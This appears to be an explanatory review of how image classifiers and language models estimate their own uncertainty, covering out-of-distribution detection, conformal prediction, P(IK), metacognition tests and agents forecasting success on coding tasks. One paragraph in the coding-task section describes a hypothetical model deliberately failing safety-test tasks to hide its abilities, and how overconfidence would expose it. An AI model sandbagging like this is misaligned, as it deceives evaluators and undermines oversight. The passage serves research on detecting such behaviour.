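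Confidence-based detectors have a different fault, because they treat uncertainty about the class as a sign of unfamiliarity. They can reject a familiar picture because it is ambiguous, and accept an aeroplane that a network trained on cats and dogs classifies as a dog with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that neither ensembles nor larger models fix the mismatch between what detectors measure and whether a picture is unfamiliar. When they kept only the features that best separated one set of unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. In practice, a developer doesn't know which unfamiliar pictures will turn up, and features chosen for one set could make detection worse on another.

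Detectors do much better when the unfamiliar pictures are very different from the familiar ones. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on very different pictures and 0.79 to 0.83 on similar ones for a group of methods tested with ImageNet as the familiar data. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* that scores on older benchmarks no longer distinguished between recent methods. On three harder benchmarks, no method was consistently best.

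In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an even harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 pictures that carried an ImageNet label but showed something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight pretrained classifiers. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, so a detector that rejected pictures at random would also accept 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

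| Best result for each approach | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| Classifier with a detector | 64.4% |
| Vision-language model, ImageNet class names only | 71.8% |
| The same with names of similar things outside ImageNet | 51.3% |
| The same with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

A vision-language model measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It can reject a picture that matches the name of something outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes better than it matches any class name. Using a language model to supply the names of about 20 similar things for each class helped considerably. The last row shows that the vision-language model could recognise most of the unfamiliar objects if it had their names. This method isn't usable in practice because nobody can list in advance everything a system will meet, so the result serves only as an upper limit.

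These pictures are harder than most, because people checking the original collection had mistaken each one for an ImageNet class. EVA-02 with its best detector accepted 65% of them as familiar, compared with 17% of the pictures in NINCO, an earlier benchmark, and 1% of a set of plants. These figures overstate how well it performs, since Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each benchmark after seeing the results.

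Larger models may help somewhat. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two detectors improved when built on larger pretrained models. The detectors used no class labels, so the objection that features are learned only to separate known classes applies only partly to them. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, however, size made little difference among the best models. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion weights, accepted 64.4%, hardly better than EVA-02 with 0.3 billion.

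### A guarantee from nine pictures

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It needs some labelled calibration pictures that the network did not train on. For each picture, the score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose nine pictures have these scores:

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.41, 0.60, 0.88

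A 90% guarantee uses the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.88. The set for each new picture includes every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 12%. A picture with class probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10% gets a set of two classes, and one with 94%, 5% and 2% gets a single class.

The guarantee holds if the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the other nine scores only one time in ten, so the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time. The network's probabilities need not be calibrated, since poor ones only make the sets larger or less informative.

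But the 90% is an average over both pictures and possible calibration sets. If 80% of the pictures are easy, the method could be right on all of those and on only half of the hard ones. With just nine calibration pictures, about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold that covers less than 72% of new pictures. With 999, the coverage is usually within two points of 90%.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Suppose fog makes the network assign the correct class a probability below 12% on three pictures in ten. The sets then contain the correct class only 70% of the time, and nothing in the method reveals the drop. If a picture shows something that is not on the network's list of classes, its set cannot contain the correct class.

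A related kind of threshold, used with language models, can fail in the same way. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes confidence cutoffs set on one collection of questions to keep error rates at or below 20%. On another collection, the error rates of five models exceeded that limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

### Handing over to a larger model

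A system that detects a likely mistake can pass the picture to a larger model. Hao and colleagues calibrate a small and a large model on the same held-out pictures, then group these pictures by the small model's confidence. In each group they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's to estimate how much accuracy the large model would add. The small model classifies the picture if the averages are 95% and 97%, a gain of two points, but the large model does so if they are 55% and 80%, a gain of 25 points. Calibration matters because an overconfident small model could report 85% in the second group, above the large model's 80%, and the picture would wrongly stay with the small model.

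*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) describes a scheme that can still use the small model's prediction after the hand-over. The scheme combines the two models' predictions only if, on the calibration data, using the small model's prediction when that model was more confident corrected more mistakes than it caused.

Hao and colleagues score a rule for handing pictures from a small model to a larger one by the share of the accuracy gap between the models that it closes, averaged over every possible division of the work. Choosing pictures at random scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.80 on clean ImageNet pictures and between 0.77 and 0.82 under mild corruption. Under the heaviest corruption, its score fell to 0.64 with noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog. In heavy fog, the small model's confidence was hardly better than chance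 at identifying the pictures that needed the larger model, although Hao and colleagues describe these results as well above random.

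## Language models judging whether they know an answer

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can read its own answer and judge whether it is correct, or judge from the question alone whether it is likely to know the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested both kinds of judgement on Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

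### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, so it is a form of after-the-fact confidence. It takes three steps to obtain:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its reply.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer questions, but less on computer programs and multi-step mathematics. Disagreement among the five answers is probably a useful sign of uncertainty, as it is in an ensemble.

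P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it produces any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model for this estimate and trained it on trivia questions. The model answered each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and ten times labeled "I don't know". The loss is then lowest when the model predicts 20/30, or 67%, for the same reason that the coin network learned to predict 80% after three heads.

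P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training had included only questions without added context. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

### Larger models and new kinds of question

Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at judging their own answers. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right more often than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, even the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell.

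P(IK) worked less well on kinds of question missing from its training. The table compares a 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four kinds of question. Neither model was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
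| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions in nearly the right order by how likely it was to know the answer, and most of its remaining error came from the scale of its estimates. On missing-word questions, it gave low estimates for nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%.

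A high AUROC could also mean that P(IK) measures how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, and looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. These gaps of five to seven points suggest that P(IK) partly reflected each model's own knowledge, but that general difficulty accounted for much of the estimate.

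### What a stated confidence can show

Most users never see a model's internal probabilities and can only ask it how sure it is. The reply is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model was trained on a vast amount of text in which people express doubt and confidence. It may say it is unsure about a point of tax law because people usually are, whether or not it knows the rule.

Some of the confidence ratings that models give look more like habits than estimates. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right on 85% of those questions. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the models' replies still clustered near the top.

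Researchers who study animals have no spoken reports to rely on, so they watch what an animal does when it can skip a difficult trial. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach to language models in two games. (Metacognition is a psychologist's term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.)

### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or handing it to a teammate. It first sees how the teammate did on other questions. Ackerman had tested the model on the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether the model handed over the ones it tended to get wrong.

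He used difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025.

A model could do well by relying on question length, since long questions are usually hard, without using any information about its own knowledge. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's length, its topic, the kind of answer it required, and human ratings of its difficulty where these existed. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remained between the decision to answer and success on the earlier test after accounting for these cues.

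Many models had a statistically significant partial correlation, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. For comparison, if a model could answer half of the questions and handed over half, an ordinary correlation of 0.3 would mean it made the right decision 65% of the time, versus 50% by tossing a coin.

A model may also use its internal confidence well even if that confidence poorly predicts whether it is right. To allow for this, Ackerman measured the correlation between the model's decisions and how evenly it had spread its probability over the possible answers in the earlier test. The correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

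In these games, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever produced a team score higher than both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. OpenAI's models usually handed over too few questions, and this was most pronounced in GPT-5. Some models also misjudged which questions were hard for them, for example by handing over questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on those.

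### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out which answer it would naturally give and then choose another.

Small changes in a prompt can alter an answer by themselves. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the prompt said only that the previous response had been lost, and calculated

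lift = (change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told they were wrong, its lift is 30/80, or 0.375. Perfect anticipation would give 1. Many recent models had a positive lift, but even the best made only about half of the changes they should have.

A higher change rate can have other causes. A model that picked one of four options at random would change its answer 75% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Ackerman ruled out random picking by showing that models with a positive lift did better than chance on the questions they had previously got wrong. He also checked whether they switched to their earlier second choice, since a model that deliberately chose implausible options would not. According to his interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*,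 GPT-4.1 switched to its second choice in 57% of its changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three other options.

The last check was whether the model's probabilities had become more evenly spread, as they would if it had only added noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both kinds of question. I think this is good evidence that these models could partly anticipate their own answers, but the ability was weak and was not associated with success in the Delegate Game.

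### Separating discrimination from caution

A model that hands over too few questions might be poor at judging what it knows, or it might only be biased toward answering. Psychologists distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells two things apart separately from any bias toward one answer.

Suppose a model must say whether a sentence is positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive sentences positive, but also 16% of the negative ones. Its sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

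d′ = z(84%) − z(16%) = 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. In this picture, each sentence gives the model a quantity of evidence. The evidence from positive sentences averages two standard deviations higher than the evidence from negative ones, and the model answers "positive" above some boundary. A more cautious model may move the boundary, but this doesn't change d′.

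An ideal observer would be more confident the farther the evidence lay from the boundary. Even so, evidence that barely separates the two kinds of sentence can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. With the boundary halfway between the two averages, the best possible results are:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
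| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's real d′ gives the M-ratio, the share of the available evidence that the model's confidence reflects. A model with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of about 2, and so an M-ratio of about 0.67. A model with a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has an M-ratio of 1. The first model has the higher AUROC because its task is easier for it, even though its confidence reflects a smaller share of the available evidence.

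Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found a reversal of this kind in real models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: telling positive sentences from negative ones, telling spoken sentences from written ones, and spotting sentences with a deleted "the". Each task used at least 10,000 sentences. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the first task than Mistral had on the second, but a lower M-ratio. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the information it had, though the best lost little.

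When told that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong, the models generally became less willing to give it. In 23 of 27 comparisons, there was no clear change in d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of case apart. A prompt can therefore make a model more cautious without making it better at the task.

AUROC is the more useful measure for deciding which of a model's answers to trust. The M-ratio is better for finding out whether a model's self-assessment could improve without the model learning more about the task. However, recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and of a general tendency toward high or low confidence.

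### A reversed ranking that was withdrawn

The M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) showed using open-ended questions. The study analysed 224,000 answers from four small open models, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers. Its first version reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. Mistral had the highest AUROC and the lowest M-ratio, 0.85, while Gemma 2 had the lowest AUROC and an M-ratio of 1.05.

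Cacioli has since withdrawn that result. Calculating d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open-ended question doesn't offer. The first version used right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, so it calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions, not how well they used their evidence.

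The scoring program also made errors, often rejecting correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, which penalised the wordier models. The July 2026 version corrects much of this and replaces the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that a model's confidence removes. This share is 0% if the confidence figures give no information about which answers are right, and 100% if they always show whether an answer is right.

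| Model | Accuracy on trivia | Uncertainty removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 58.4% | 26.3% | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 20.6% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 15.1% | 0.76 |

The two measures now give the same order. The difference also affects how much each model gains from answering only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Accuracy rises by 26 points for the base Llama model and by 17 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 is still more accurate, at 80% compared with 74%, because its accuracy was higher on the full set of questions.

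The ranking isn't firm, since the instruction-trained Llama model came first and Mistral last on a second set of questions. Cacioli estimates that 18% of the answers the corrected program still rejects are right. But for all four models, confidence on the trivia questions was least informative when the topic was science and technology.

### Features for known and unknown names

All of these tests use behaviour as evidence of self-knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for self-knowledge in the activations of language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something recognisable in the text.

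Ferrando and colleagues found some features in a base model that became active when it recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others that became active when it did not. By changing these features, they could make the model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it would otherwise have said it didn't know. The same features controlled refusals in the version later trained as a chatbot, so chat training had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use.

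Anthropic's researchers traced a similar circuit in Claude in 2025. Claude says by default that it can't answer, but features for known entities switch this refusal off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan suppresses the refusal, while the invented name Michael Batkin does not. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* recounts that when the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin and suppressed the refusal, Claude confidently made up an answer.

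Something similar could happen without any interference if a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has not stored the fact in question. Nothing would then stop the model from producing a plausible guess. The experiments show that this mechanism can make a model confidently invent answers, but Anthropic's suggestion that it is a common cause of such answers in ordinary use remains a hypothesis.

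Recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about the person or thing named, much as an unfamiliar picture was different from an uncertain class for image classifiers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) makes the same distinction and compares the activations of four Polish language models for well-known and obscure athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A model may also fail to use the information in its activations. *Abstention geometry* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline to reply. Better detection of unanswerable questions might therefore not make such a model decline many more of them unless training also connects detection to abstention.

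### How recent models do

Dai and Wang's figures for 2026 combine three tests: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, school mathematics problems, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.88 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 0.84 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 0.80 | 13% |
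| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.79 | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.74 | 17% |

A stated confidence can thus be a useful guide to errors even if the model partly copies it from the way people talk. More accurate models do not always give more useful confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than either Llama model, but its confidence was less informative and less well calibrated. Dai and Wang also report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92, and slightly higher ones when the scale ran from 0 to 20. Cacioli's objection applies to these ratios because the tasks are not choices between two answers.

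Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions in how closely the models' decisions tracked their knowledge. But in his interim report, he found that models tended to answer too many reasoning questions themselves, especially in the short-answer version, where they were seldom right.

Favourite numbers can produce a related error, also seen in people, called the hard–easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. When GPT-5.2 gives 95% confidence, it is right 85% of the time. Those two figures are measured, but suppose for illustration that half of the questions are easy and it gets 99% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 71% right. It is then underconfident by 4 points on the easy half and overconfident by 24 on the hard half. Replacing every 95 with 85 would correct the average but leave the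 model underconfident by 14 points on easy questions and overconfident by 14 on hard ones. As with the constant forecaster, no single replacement number can be correct for both halves.

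## Language models predicting whether they will succeed at a task

P(IK) measures a model's confidence before it answers questions that take it only seconds. Barkan and colleagues tested the same kind of confidence on programming tasks, some of which take an agent many steps. They also tested whether models' forecasts improve when the models are given a record of past results, or as they work through a task.

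### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

BigCodeBench is a programming benchmark of 1,140 tasks, each of which requires writing a Python function that passes a set of tests. Barkan and colleagues showed the tasks to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the task yet, and warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

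Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to distinguish the tasks better, although most still did this less well than several Llama and GPT models, as measured by AUROC. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend with capability.

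Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers to compare the models with. They cite experiments by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models usually distinguished their successes from their failures at least as well as people did. The models' AUROCs in those experiments were similar to those on the coding tasks, so weakness at predicting success may not be unique to machines.

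Overconfidence could also expose a model that tries to hide its abilities. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a safety test but predicts that it will solve 85%, and it aims to score 50%. It would deliberately fail 41% of the tasks (35/85), chosen at random, and would therefore score only 35% (59% of 60%). Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

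### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid one dollar for a correct program and cost one dollar for an incorrect one. The model stated its estimated chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed. All of this stayed in the model's input, so it could learn from its record.

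Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that none had. They used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, which for nine contracts makes 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and the earlier results gave no clue about which kind would come next. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so Barkan and colleagues replaced the few tasks that didn't fit the pattern for them.)

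A perfect forecaster accepts only the solvable half and earns an average of 50 cents a contract, or $4.50 over nine. A model that accepts everything wins as often as it loses and earns nothing on average, as does one that declines everything. In general,

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model can therefore earn more without discriminating any better. Suppose a forecaster has an AUROC of 0.76, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. Its profit depends on how cautious it is:

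| Cutoff | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | All contracts accepted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 84% | 91% | 7 cents |
| Middle | 69% | 31% | 50% | 19 cents |
| High | 31% | 7% | 19% | 12 cents |

The models that learned from failure did so mainly by raising their low cutoff towards the middle. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC rose only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average forecast as far as 50%.

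The prompt described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, and instructed the models to be more careful afterwards. The models that became more cautious were therefore partly following instructions, and the others failed to learn even with this help.

The models also saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so a model that declined too many could not find out that it could have completed them. A KWIK learner, by contrast, sees the correct output only after it abstains.

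The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. The original models all had the same result on each task included, so a model could predict its own success well by judging how hard a task is for language models in general. The experiment left out the 676 tasks on which the models' results differed, where self-knowledge would have helped a model's predictions most.

### Consistent decisions from wrong forecasts

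A model could lose money because its forecasts are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time. In each group, they looked for the forecast cutoff that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fitted the cutoff.

The cutoff also shows how a model weighs losses against gains. At the cutoff p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

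p × benefit of winning a dollar = (1 − p) × harm of losing a dollar

With a cutoff of 75%, losing a dollar counts three times as much as winning one. All the models had cutoffs above 50%, so they were all risk-averse in this sense. A small drop in confidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of contracts a model accepts. At a 75% cutoff, for example, lowering a forecast from 80% to 70% changes the decision from yes to no.

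Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, given the forecasts, but their evidence is stronger for consistency than for rationality. Each model wrote its forecast and decision in the same short reply, so it is unsurprising that the two agreed. A model that accepts 95% of contracts would also appear at least 95% consistent, because a cutoff of zero fits every contract it accepted. They checked that each model preferred more money to less, but the equation above guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 100%.

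Another possible explanation for the apparent risk aversion is that the models partly discount their own stated forecasts. If a model's 75% forecasts come true only half the time, it is right to decline any task it gives a lower chance of success, even if it weighs gains and losses equally.

Still, because the model's decisions depend on its forecasts, lowering the forecasts or raising the cutoff should improve many decisions without changing how the model weighs gains and losses. But in the example above, even the best cutoff earns only 19 cents out of a possible 50. To earn the rest, the model would have to get better at telling the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

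### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent must change a project's code to fix a reported fault, and tests then check the result. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of these, allowing up to 70 commands for each. After every command, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

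Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked on the problems, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. Only four of the ten models and settings tested were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first command. Models that could reason at length before replying did no better than the others.

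The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew faster on problems they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail. Suppose a model starts at 70% confidence on every problem. Early on, it might reach 90% on the problems it will solve and 75% on those it will fail, which separates the two groups well. If both later approach 95%, the difference almost disappears. When asked to reflect on their submitted work, several Sonnet models again became significantly better at telling their successes from their failures.

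Some of the measured overconfidence may come from grading errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected a model's solutions to all 82, its true success rate would be only 16 percentage points higher than measured. Grading errors can't fully explain a larger gap between predicted and measured success unless many of the other 362 problems have faulty tests too.

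Faulty tests can also make discrimination look worse than it is, because they count a model's justified confidence in a correct solution as a mistake. But faulty tests can't explain why the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked, since the tests were the same throughout.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. They asked a second agent, built on the same model, to forecast whether the first would succeed. The second agent could read the code but not run it. The table gives its average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

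| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
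| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Here confidence fell during the work, then jumped when the second agent saw the finished code. The lower confidence during the work was of little use for predicting failure, because average confidence in successful attempts stayed within five points of that in failed ones. Confidence may have fallen here but risen in Barkan and colleagues' experiment partly because these tasks were harder, and partly because the prompt asked the second agent to look for signs of confusion in someone else's work. If such details determine whether confidence rises or falls, these changes are probably a poor measure of progress.

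For all three models, forecasts made before attempting a task were slightly better at separating successes from failures than forecasts made afterward, although the differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. One explanation is that seeing plausible code makes an agent more confident. In a task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent initially forecast a 45% chance of success because it doubted that it could find the right name for a setting without outside documentation. The reviewing agent saw a tidy solution and raised the forecast to 82%, but the solution failed.

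### A test on newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models released in 2026 on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with public weights. The other two models are small enough to run on a personal device, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. Each model received only the task description before making its forecast. Overconfidence is in percentage points.

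| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 22% | 41 |

All three were still overconfident, and slightly more so on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder. The better models were less overconfident, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they predicted much lower success rates. On TBLite, Tmax-9B predicted a success rate only about three points lower than Qwen3.5-9B did, but its actual success rate was 13 points higher.

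On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the smaller model's prediction apparently reflected how manageable the task looked but did not account for the model's own weakness. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

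GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.20 by ignoring the descriptions and always predicting its average success rate of 73%. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and would have scored about 0.25 by always predicting their own average success rates. For all three models, therefore, the errors in scale outweighed the benefit of telling tasks apart. The test did not include any of the leading closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

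### Effort, ability and the spread of predictions

Some questions may predict a model's success better than asking how likely it is to succeed. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) borrowed such questions from psychology and tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, from chess to translation. After answering a question, each model rated its effort, ability, understanding and confidence from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was.

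For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than ratings of confidence, and higher effort ratings predicted failure. Choosing the best rating for each model raised AUROC by an average of about 7 to 10 points over confidence alone. This range somewhat overstates the practical gain, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best rating after seeing the results. Effort usually predicted best on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence were better for recalling facts. The emotional ratings added little.

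They also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence, but this is harder to interpret. An effort rating of 7 isn't a probability, so any measure of its calibration depends on how one converts it into a chance of success, whereas AUROC can be calculated from the ratings directly.

The models gave all these ratings after answering. In a further experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to reflect before answering a hard question and let them decline it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28% of the questions when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 35% of those it answered after reflecting on its confidence, and on 39% after reflecting on the effort required. It also became better at declining the questions it would have got wrong. Whether GPT-5.2 mini reflected on effort or confidence made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash declined almost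 none of the questions it would have got wrong, although its ratings contained useful information.

A model's rating of its skill at a whole class of problems is less reliable. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on making predictions from tables of data, such as whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Each model first read a description of the data and rated how well it would do. The three weaker models' ratings did not correlate with their results. GPT-4o's ratings correlated somewhat with its results but were still a poor guide to them.

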